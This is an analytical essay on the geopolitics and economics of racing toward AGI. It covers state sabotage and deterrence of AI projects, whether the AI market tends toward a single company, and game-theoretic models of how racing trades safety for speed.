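A company can keep copies of its models and code in several places, so if malware spoils a training run, the developers can go back to the last good version. MIRI therefore expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. It cites Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI companies use a variety of hardware, and operators who noticed an attack could turn off the power.

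In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. He expects AI to change some of the reasons for this shortfall more than others.

Destroying data centres would do more lasting damage than sabotaging software, because chips are harder to replace. But even a short delay could be valuable to a follower. If it is six months behind, sabotage that delays the leader by six months would erase the lead, provided that the leader does not retaliate in kind. MIRI is probably right that the prospect of a delay would not make a determined leader give up, but the follower may only need to stay close. A country with no serious AI programme gains less, because it would have to keep repeating the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in this position, such as Russia,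 might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader or stealing its models.

A rival may also not need to attack if it can steal the leader's model. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay counts stealing a model's weights as a form of MAIM because it narrows the gap between the two sides. Software is easy to copy, which helps the follower, but only if it has enough chips to use the stolen model.

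Some of these options will weaken as the leader's AI improves. A leader with much better AI could use it to find spies, repair vulnerabilities and reject corrupted data, but protecting a large building from missiles would be harder. A follower that waited too long might therefore lose the option of quieter sabotage and have to choose between accepting defeat and starting a war.

### Would a leader believe the threat?

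The leader can also make threats. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same policy to show that vague thresholds can deter. If this policy protects the American power grid, it might also protect American data centres, and China would then be the side that backed down.

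Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a different problem. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that stops its AI programme under threat loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it might as well carry on and hope the attack fails. Rehman et al. also worry that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early.

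Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a leader under threat would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that rivals could aim their threats at the riskiest methods instead of at AI as a whole. The second point answers the objection better, because a leader that could keep most of its AI programme by giving up fully automated research would have something to lose by refusing. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that any race to superintelligence risks mistaken attacks, with or without MAIM. That is true, but governments may order attacks on data centres more readily if they come to regard such attacks as a normal response to AI progress.

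Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM will describe what happens, taking the United States as the leader and China as the follower. He puts the chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it at about 70 per cent, and thinks it may fail to expect this partly because many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. If China does expect it, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Together these make

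0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

By the same estimates, there is a 42 per cent chance that China delays the United States by six months, whether or not the United States then backs down. These are one person's guesses, but a leader that took them seriously would have to account for its rivals in its plans.

### Does a large prize make deterrence impossible?

A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the advantage of being first destroys deterrence. It says each side fears losing the race more than it fears an unsafe AGI, so each has a reason to launch an unfinished system before its rival does. The commentary calls this the "suicide region", a term that also appears in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

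The argument relies on what that paper calls the cancellation effect. Suppose that AGI carries a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, whoever builds it. If a state is sure that its rival will build AGI anyway, it faces that risk whether or not it races. The risk therefore cancels out of the state's decision, which depends only on who gets the prize.

But the state can ignore the risk only if it cannot stop its rival. If sabotage or an agreement might prevent both sides from building AGI, holding back can lower the risk. The Lowy Institute's argument also assumes that losing the race means certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty, but a country with a secure nuclear deterrent might avoid both.

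Sabotage could leave both sides worse off. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a formal model, written for RAND, in which the United States and China would grow fastest if both cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Wonder weapons, repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike all make the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition often supports cooperation by letting each side punish betrayal later. Cooperation becomes possible in the model when both sides also face growing shared risks, such as misuse or misaligned AI.

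*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. It includes the size of the lead because the leader may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the follower is tempted to cut corners to catch up. The model gives thresholds for how damaging a race must be before pausing is in each state's own interest. Neither model can establish how damaging a race would actually be, but both suggest that a state's beliefs about losing control of AI matter as much as its beliefs about its rival.

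### What can followers do without attacking?

Countries behind the United States in AI could form an alliance with a larger combined economy and share chips, researchers and models. But many of the countries that would add most to the alliance are American allies and depend on the United States for their defence.

The same problem limits chip-making inputs as leverage. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. The Netherlands has ASML, and Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, but neither is likely to cut off the United States. China has more reason to use such leverage. In October 2025 it announced controls on rare-earth exports that would have affected chip production, then suspended them after talks with the United States.

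Restrictions on inputs also take time to work. They stop the leader from building its next data centres, but the leader keeps the chips it already has, and those might be enough for an intelligence explosion driven by better software. Followers in Sytsma's simulations also did better when they acted early.

A follower could also try to make defeat less damaging. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States build up its resilience and its defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A follower could do the same. In the example above, a follower that expected to keep 70 points after losing the race, instead of 20, would have no reason to attack even if it were certain to lose. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly proposes mutual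 restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war.

A follower's remaining option is to bargain for a share of the benefits, and the ability to sabotage gives it something to trade. In the example with p at 90 per cent, the follower should refuse any deal worth less than 49 points, although it could expect only 28 if it had no way to act. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calculates what percentage of the prize the winner could share to remove the incentive to race. It suggests doing so through windfall clauses, which are promises to give away part of any enormous profits from AI.

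A windfall clause is still a promise, so the commitment problem applies to it too. The leader could make its offer more believable by handing over something valuable in advance, such as shares in its AI companies, data centres on the follower's territory or a copy of the model. The follower would keep these even if the leader later changed its mind, although a leader with a decisive advantage might be able to take them back.

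Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a replacement without this restriction. The follower would have to verify the training, and the United States might not want to give up so much control. Delaney adds that a leader with a decisive advantage would almost certainly win, but would still have to give something up to win. It might leave its rival alone because trade was worth more than conquest, which would make a promise of restraint easier to believe.

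### How long does the window stay open?

A rival with nuclear weapons will probably still be able to do serious damage to the leader's AI programme when the first AGI appears. The system will need large data centres, and missiles can reach them however far behind the rival's own AI is. The rival will lose this ability later, once the leader can protect its computing power and survive or prevent retaliation. Rivals without nuclear weapons are in a weaker position. They depend mainly on allies, hackers and whatever supplies they control, and they need to use these earlier.

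Faster AI progress would shorten the window most, because governments need time to collect evidence, consult their allies and decide whether to risk a war. Large stockpiles of chips, secret or dispersed data centres and AI that defends computer networks would shorten it too. A leader also needs some of these measures to prevent theft. Delaney notes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose the highest level of security at American laboratories, because such security would leave rivals with less information and make physical attacks more likely.

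*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verifying AGI research slows the race during development but makes the final stage, when one side might break out, less stable. If inspectors report that a rival is close to AGI, the other side learns that it has little time left to stop that rival.

Experts disagree about whether a shorter window would be safer. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which states cannot tell how advanced their rivals are, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger, because it encourages companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which a leader has little reason to offer when its discoveries could help its rivals. Without that openness, a follower in a faster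 race would have less time to decide and no better evidence.

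## Does the AI market tend toward a single company?

A government that falls behind in AI can threaten a rival's data centres, but companies compete mainly for customers, staff, chips and investors' money. A company that won every customer would not automatically have power over its competitors. They could keep doing research with money from investors or other businesses, return with a better model, or ask a government to break up the winner. A company could also gain power over its rivals without selling anything, for example by keeping a superhuman hacking system to itself.

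The market still affects who reaches AGI first, because sales pay for research. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) describes a "compute feedback loop" in which better AI earns more revenue, which buys more computing power, which produces better AI. A company with nearly all of the industry's revenue could outspend everyone else on chips.

### When one producer is cheaper than two

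*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) explains why AI might favour a single producer. A company has to spend a great deal to train a model before it can sell anything, but answering one more question costs little. The same model can also check code, plan holidays and give health advice, so the company can spread its training costs over many industries.

Suppose developing a competitive model costs $10 billion a year (F) and running it costs $1 per task (c). If customers want Q tasks a year, the average cost per task is F/Q + c with one producer and 2F/Q + c with two.

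| Tasks per year | Average cost, one producer | Average cost, two producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $11.00 | $21.00 |
| 10 billion | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| 100 billion | $1.10 | $1.20 |

The second producer always adds $10 billion to the total, but in a large market this hardly changes the average. Two producers can even be cheaper if a single giant company runs its models less efficiently. If c₁ is the running cost per task with one producer and c₂ the cost with two, one producer is cheaper only when

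F > Q(c₁ − c₂).

The single company could waste up to $1 per task and still be cheaper if there are 10 billion tasks, but only up to 10 cents if there are 100 billion. Its customers might pay more in either case, because a company without competitors doesn't have to pass on its savings.

The number of companies that can survive depends on how much customers pay above running costs. At a price of $3 per task, 10 billion tasks bring in $20 billion above running costs, which is enough for two companies that each spend $10 billion on development. If the development cost tripled while the number of tasks only doubled, there would be $40 billion to cover costs of $30 billion per company, and only one could survive. Korinek and Vipra could not say whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

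So far, spending on computing and revenue have risen at similar rates. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. According to You and Bye, the two companies' combined annualized revenue grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Part of the spending is presumably the running cost of serving customers. The larger that part is, the less a company gains from being the only producer.

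*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that high training costs no longer protect any company from competition. Its main evidence is DeepSeek-R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. But Korinek and Vipra note that such figures usually cover only the final training run, not the earlier experiments. R1 also came out four months after o1, so it is good evidence that a follower can cheaply match an existing model, but weaker evidence that anyone can cheaply build the next one.

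### Users, chips and distribution

A popular model gives its owner more conversations to learn from, which could improve the model and attract more users. Korinek and Vipra think this matters less than it did for search engines or social networks, because user data is not the main source of improvement in AI models. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who shows that learning from data can even favour the company that is behind, if each extra piece of data adds much less than the one before. In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, Gans also separates the market for training data from the market for data a model needs when someone uses it, such as a hospital's patient records. The company with the best model doesn't automatically control those records.

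Habit may protect the leading company more than data does. People who are used to one chatbot often don't try another, and a flat monthly fee discourages them from paying for two.

The market for AI chips is much more concentrated than the market for AI models. Korinek and Vipra cite an early-2024 estimate that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chain, argues that the chain's structure determines where companies can gain market power. It adds that concentration alone doesn't prove market power, since a company may have a large share just because it is more efficient.

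Cloud companies supply AI laboratories, distribute their models and compete with them. According to a headline in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, 47 per cent of Anthropic's revenue depends on Amazon and Google. Google also sells its own competing Gemini models, designs its own AI chips and can put Gemini into the email and office software that people already use.

*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a company that sells access to its AI and also competes with its customers. Such a company can profit by giving those customers worse terms than it gives its own products. The model assumes one dominant supplier, but businesses had three major suppliers in April 2026, so a customer that one of them treated badly could turn to another.

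### Why competitors keep appearing

New companies can build leading models quickly if they have enough money. Elon Musk's xAI had one of the top three models 17 months after he founded it. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had built models better than the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of every other model a year earlier.

Investors fund much of this competition. Each hopes to own part of a future monopoly, but together they finance enough companies to prevent one. In October 2024 OpenAI insisted that backers of its latest funding round not invest in its rivals, but other investors could still do so. Amazon invested in Anthropic, and *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?* (Smith, 2026) reports that Amazon was later considering investing $50 billion in OpenAI as well.

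Companies that earn their money from other products can afford to give models away. Meta released its early Llama models for free because it made its money from advertising and had started too late to sell a leading model. Imitation and open-weight releases also give customers cheaper alternatives within months of a leading model's launch.

### The market in late 2026

OpenAI has lost the dominant position it had in 2023. At the end of that year, its models took 69 per cent of spending on generative AI, counting sales by both OpenAI and Microsoft, and Google was second with 7 per cent. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), which uses a different measure, finds that OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent between early 2023 and early 2026, while DeepSeek went from nothing to 13 per cent within 18 months. The four largest companies' combined share fell from about 95 to 81 per cent.

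The same paper reports that the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index fell 54 per cent, from 4,558 to about 2,090. The index adds up the squares of all companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal companies score 2,000. The paper calls the new level "moderately concentrated", but under the guidelines that American antitrust agencies adopted in 2023, anything above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The market has moved away from monopoly but is still concentrated in a handful of large companies.

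Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI in reported revenue. According to You and Bye, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year at the end of July 2026 and OpenAI's at over $40 billion a year in August, in a market approaching $200 billion. Those figures would be about a third and a fifth of the total. For late November, Parekh gives $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI.

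The two companies can't be compared as precisely as these figures suggest. Wallstreetcn, relaying an October Bloomberg report, says Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of such sales. Both figures are also a short period's sales scaled up to a full year. OpenAI expected to earn only about $35 billion in all of 2026.

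Market shares in AI differ greatly depending on whether they are measured by usage or revenue. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that on its service, which gives customers access to models from dozens of companies, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31 per cent in early December 2025 to 78 per cent in late November 2026, but closed models still took nearly three quarters of the money. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports a similar split at Vercel, which also routes requests to AI models. In August, open-weight models had 56 per cent of tokens there and 14 per cent of estimated spending. Customers of the two services were therefore paying about eight to ten times as much per token for closed models.

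The most popular model changes often. Graylin writes that the top model in the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. Using Vercel's data, Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that models have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history* reports that when TypeSafe AI launched its model Jev in September, the share of teams that tried it on the first day was more than double that of any other recent launch.

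But customers who switch to a new model don't always switch companies. In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December, the ten most-used models came from eight companies, and DeepSeek had the top two. Over the previous month, use of the older DeepSeek model fell by 37 per cent while use of its updated version rose by 141 per cent, so some customers had probably upgraded without changing company. Tencent's Hy4 flash is a better example of how quickly demand can shift. It was new that month and ranked third for the month, but its use fell by 65 per cent in the latest week.

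Even the lead in spending can pass from one company to another. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that on 30 November, Google's models took in more money on OpenRouter than Anthropic's for the first time that year. All these data come from services that make switching easy and so attract people who like to switch. A bank that has spent a year fitting one company's model into its systems would be slower to switch.

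### What a small gap does to prices

The average price per token on OpenRouter fell by 84 per cent between early January and late November 2026, while the number of paid tokens grew 52-fold and spending 8.4-fold. Part of the fall comes from customers moving to cheaper models. The price of a given level of ability has also dropped, by about a factor of ten each year according to an estimate in *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026).

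Artificial Analysis's *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (November 2026) gives an extreme example of how much less a weaker model can cost. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and Muse Ember scored 36 at about a fiftieth of the cost per task. A customer whose work Ember can do has little reason to pay for Wonder. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, November 2026), so it can presumably do some work that neither Meta model can.

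A leader can charge at most its rival's price plus the extra value customers get from the better model. Suppose a task is worth $10 to a customer when the leader's AI does it, and running either company's model costs $1. If the rival charges $1 for a result worth $9.50, the leader can charge up to $1.50. If the rival's result is worth only $4, the leader can charge up to $7.

A lead of a few points on an index may or may not let a company charge more. Two models may be equally good at summarising emails, while only one can find a dangerous flaw in a bank's software. A leader can therefore charge more only for tasks that no other company's model can do well, and only until a competitor catches up. Anthropic has little advantage of this kind over OpenAI. Parekh gives their best models the same score and the same top price, $40, presumably for a million tokens of output.

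When two sellers offer nearly the same product, each can win customers by undercutting the other until the price barely covers running costs. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market was close to it in 2024. Prices that low leave nothing to pay for training, so companies depend on investors to cover their losses. This competition could still end in a monopoly. Korinek and Vipra point out that many online platforms also competed fiercely and lost money for years, until most gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

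### "None of that matters"

Some people at the leading companies think AGI will make all of this irrelevant. Smith told current or former OpenAI staff that he was worried about the company's high running costs, its dependence on suppliers and how easily customers could replace its models. They replied that none of it mattered, because OpenAI would reach AGI first.

Smith answers that "Pascal's Wager is not a business model". Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Smith thinks the OpenAI argument works the same way. It assumes that AGI will be godlike and arrive suddenly, and that a company one day ahead will win everything forever. He sees no sign that such a system might appear overnight, and doubts that Amazon or Nvidia is investing on that basis. He also notes that early leaders often lose, as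 Yahoo, BlackBerry and Nokia did.

He is right that the argument needs very strong assumptions, but the version with a one-day lead is the most extreme. Korinek and Vipra describe a more plausible one, in which AI that speeds up AI research lets the leading laboratory pull further and further ahead.

Even in that case, the present market would matter because the laboratory has to pay its bills until it reaches AGI. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion, roughly eleven times each company's annualized revenue. A company that cannot earn or borrow such sums will not be the first to reach AGI. Every leading laboratory can also offer investors the same bet that it will get there first, and at most one of those bets can succeed.

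### Creating value and capturing it

AI could be very valuable without making its developers rich. In the example above, each task creates $9 of value (the $10 benefit minus the $1 running cost). The leader keeps $6 of this when the rival's model is much worse, but only 50 cents when the rival's model is nearly as good, which leaves the customer with $8.50. Users keep even more when the model is free, and Korinek and Vipra note that giving a model away produces the largest possible benefit for consumers.

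The profits may also go to companies other than the model developers. Nicolas points out that email and the web use open standards that nobody has to pay for, yet companies built on them are worth trillions of dollars. In AI, the winners might be chipmakers, cloud companies or businesses that use cheap models well. Graylin expects the advantage to shift to whoever deploys AI most effectively across an economy.

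An AI that could do any office job would be worth far more than today's models, but if three companies offered one, competition could push its price down towards the cost of running it. That cost would depend largely on chips. If Nvidia still dominated the chip market, it might earn more from AGI than the companies that built it.

But the owner of AGI might not want to sell it. It could open its own law firm, drug company and software business, and keep the profits that its customers would otherwise have made. Customers' freedom to switch between models would no longer protect rival AI companies, because the owner would be competing with those customers. Korinek and Vipra write that with AGI, the market for AI models "would be the entire economy", and that controlling it would also bring political and social power. A competitor with its own AGI could do the same a few months later, so the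 owner would need a way to stay ahead.

Today's prices cannot show whether a leading AI company could escape competition, because they cover only the models that companies have chosen to sell, and AI has only begun to speed up research. A leader that was starting to escape competition might keep its best model for its own use for longer, or raise its prices for difficult work without losing customers. Its revenue might also keep growing after competitors had matched its public models, though good salespeople could produce the same result.

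## How does believing that the winner takes all change a race?

People who expect the first company that reaches AGI to win everything, like the OpenAI staff Smith spoke to, have a reason to hurry and to skip safety tests that would slow them down. Rendall and colleagues think fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage could push officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Game theorists have built models to work out how strongly such a belief should affect a race. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own choice.

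### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams that are trying to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, which it cannot change, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is:

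- 1 if it wins and its AI is safe
- 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI is safe
- 0 if there is a disaster.

Enmity, written e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. It is therefore this model's version of the winner's advantage, and an e of 1 means that the winner takes all.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the follower would have to choose a safety level just below s − Δ. It would then win with an AI that is safe with a probability of about s − Δ, so overtaking is worth s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The follower will stay behind as long as

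s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means that s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as careful as it can without losing. It therefore chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is enmity, or total safety if Δ is larger than e. The follower never wins in this equilibrium, but it still determines how careful the leader can be. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is only 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. With the same lead, the risk falls to 60 per cent if enmity is 0.5, and the leader can take every precaution if enmity is 0.2.

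Armstrong and colleagues compare this with two settings in which the teams know less. They assume that nature draws each team's capability at random between 0 and μ, so a large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. If there are n teams and none of them knows any capability, even its own, a small cut in safety of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only in the 1/n of cases in which the team wins. The gain and the loss balance when

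se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If each team knows only its own capability x, the equilibrium is s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take fewer precautions. In both settings, safety cannot go above 1. With μ at 1.5, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
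| 2 teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Enmity raises the risk in every column because losing is worse when teams are enemies. Adding teams usually raises the risk too. A team that knows nothing is less likely to win when it has more competitors, so it is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. When everyone knows everything, extra teams make it more likely that one is close behind the leader.

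Information is dangerous in this model because some teams learn from it that they need to gamble. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, all take the same precautions. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams cut corners, and when teams also know each other's, those in a close contest cut corners. But if enmity is low, the table shows that it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own.

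The rule about the number of teams has an exception. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, having more teams makes a weak, reckless winner less likely. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

### When information makes a race safer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the smallest difference in score decides the race. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think this is unrealistic, because luck and unforeseen technical problems also affect who finishes first. They give each of two teams a chance of winning that depends on its score, k:

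chance that team 1 wins = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

Here e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. The number m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 in score gives a team a 52 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6, and 88 per cent if m is 20. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the special case in which m is infinite.

Emery and colleagues find that telling teams about each other's capabilities raises the risk when the teams are close, because they compete harder, and lowers it when they are far apart, because they relax. In a less decisive race, cutting corners improves a team's chance of winning only slightly, so teams that know they are far apart become much more careful. Teams that don't know where their rivals stand can't rule out a close contest. In an example with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, knowing the rival's capability makes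 the race more dangerous only if m is above about 6. The race is still at least as safe as in either of these cases when teams don't know even their own capabilities, but no real laboratory knows so little about itself.

More decisive races are also more dangerous under most of the parameter values that Emery and colleagues tried. The belief that the winner takes all combines two claims that each make teams less careful: the loser gets nothing (high enmity), and a small lead is enough to win (high decisiveness).

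Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's AI is dangerous too. The risk is higher in these races, partly because losers tend to be weaker teams that take fewer safety precautions, and partly because each team leaves some of the safety work to the other.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Many advocates of racing describe AI this way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that the case for racing to AGI has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. They reject that case because they think advocates may overestimate the benefits of racing and overlook that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online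 essay by a philosophy teacher, criticizes the comparison to a prisoner's dilemma and quotes Aschenbrenner as an example of it.

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows when the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance x, less than one half, of being first. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

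When the rival has already accelerated, both countries will pay c whatever happens. The other country should then accelerate too, because that raises its chance of being first at no extra cost. When the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, but adds the cost c. It is worth doing if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If this inequality holds, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise it is a coordination game, or trust dilemma, in which each country prefers the baseline as long as it expects the other to do the same. In the examples below, A is 100 and x is 0.25.

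| What the two countries do | B = 20, c = 10 | B = 20, c = 30 | B = 80, c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| This country alone accelerates | 70 | 50 | 85 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| The rival alone accelerates | 30 | 10 | 75 |

In the first column of numbers, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. Raising the loss from a catastrophe to 30 removes the incentive to accelerate alone. Raising the loser's payoff to 80 also removes it, even with the catastrophe no worse than before. So even when two governments agree entirely about the dangers of AI, the kind of race they are in can depend on what they expect to happen to the loser.

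How much trust a trust dilemma requires also follows from the payoffs. Write g for (0.5 − x)(A − B), the gain from accelerating, and q for the probability that the rival will keep to the baseline. Holding back is better when

q > g/c.

A country has to be at least 67 per cent sure that its rival will cooperate when B is 20 and c is 30, but only 50 per cent sure when B is 80 and c is 10. In a prisoner's dilemma, g/c is above 1, so even complete trust would not be enough. The two kinds of race can still be similar in practice, because rivals who suspect each other will hardly ever escape a trust dilemma with a g/c of 0.95.

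*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma in another way, by assuming that each side values its own capability minus ψ times its rival's. Because safety work slows progress, both sides do as little of it as possible. They would do the same even if neither cared about its rival (ψ = 0), because the formula leaves out the harm from misaligned AI.

### Can repetition help?

Countries can revise their decisions, so Abraham and colleagues also let them choose again in every round until AGI arrives. In the meantime, each earns an income from ordinary AI. The countries agree to keep to the baseline, and if either one breaks the agreement, both accelerate from then on. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Let b be each country's income per round if both hold back, d its income if both accelerate, and f the income of a country that accelerates alone.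 The agreement lasts if

c + (p/(1 − p))(b − d) > (1 − p)g + p(f − d).

In the prisoner's dilemma in the table, g is 20 and c is 10. Suppose b is 3, d is 2 and f is 5. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, the left side is 19 and the right side is 4.7, so the agreement lasts. If the chance is 50 per cent, the left side is 11 and the right side is 11.5, so each country would do better to break the agreement. Punishment is less of a deterrent in this case because the game is more likely to end before the punishment begins.

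An agreement to go slowly may therefore be easiest to keep while AGI seems far away, which is when governments see the least need for one. The example also assumes that, in the meantime, both countries do better by holding back than by racing (b is larger than d). That would be false if accelerating also gave both countries better products to sell. A country can only punish violations it detects, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise verification.

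### If the loser keeps 30 per cent

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* adds two things to the RAND model. One state may be ahead of the other, and neither can be sure how much capability superintelligence will require. The model has four variables:

- **Δ**, the capability gap between the leader and the follower.
- **W**, the winner's advantage. The winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W.
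- **C**, the cost to both states of losing control of superintelligence, compared with a value of 1 for winning safely.
- **σ**, technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a lead in capability affects who wins.

Each state either pauses, which removes the risk, or races. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of losing control. The appendix gives the condition for a mutual pause to be stable. At parity, where Δ is 0, it is

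C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × 0.5 − 1.

With σ at 0.1 and the winner's advantage, W, at 1, a pause can last only if C is at least 1.59. If W is 0.7, C has to be only 0.81. So if both states put C at 1.2, a pause can last when W is 0.7 but not when it is 1. The table gives one state's expected payoff from each choice.

| Rival's choice | Own choice | W = 1 | W = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.50 | 0.65 |
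| Pause | Race | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Race | Pause | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Race | Race | 0.25 | 0.37 |

When the winner takes everything, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. When the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, a state should pause if it is at least about 73 per cent sure that its rival will pause too. It needs to be that sure because pausing alone would still leave it worse off.

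The paper calls the first situation Preemption and the second Trust. In a third, Safe Harmony, C is so high that each state would pause even if its rival raced. At parity, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, C must be nearly 9 for this to happen, so a state would have to consider losing control almost nine times as bad as winning is good.

In the remaining situation, Subversion, the leader pauses while the follower races. For example, if W is 1, C is 2 and Δ is 0.2, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both states make the same choice. The leader is better off pausing even if the follower races, since it still has a 62 per cent chance of winning and avoids adding to the danger. The follower is better off racing because it has little chance of winning otherwise. Two equal states with the same C could have agreed to pause, so a clear lead can make an agreement harder to reach.

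More uncertainty has the opposite effect. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, equal states that expect the winner to take everything can keep a mutual pause once C reaches 0.76. This agrees with Emery and colleagues' finding about decisiveness, because cutting corners is less tempting when it is less likely to settle the race.

The paper argues that governments' estimates of C are rising, and cites open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes for testing AI. These are good evidence of growing concern, but a government can fund a testing institute without thinking that losing control would be worse than losing to its rival. The model also ends as soon as one state has superintelligence, so it leaves out the danger from a losing state that continues its own project.

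### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, each devotes a larger fraction to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical market size, companies keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them.

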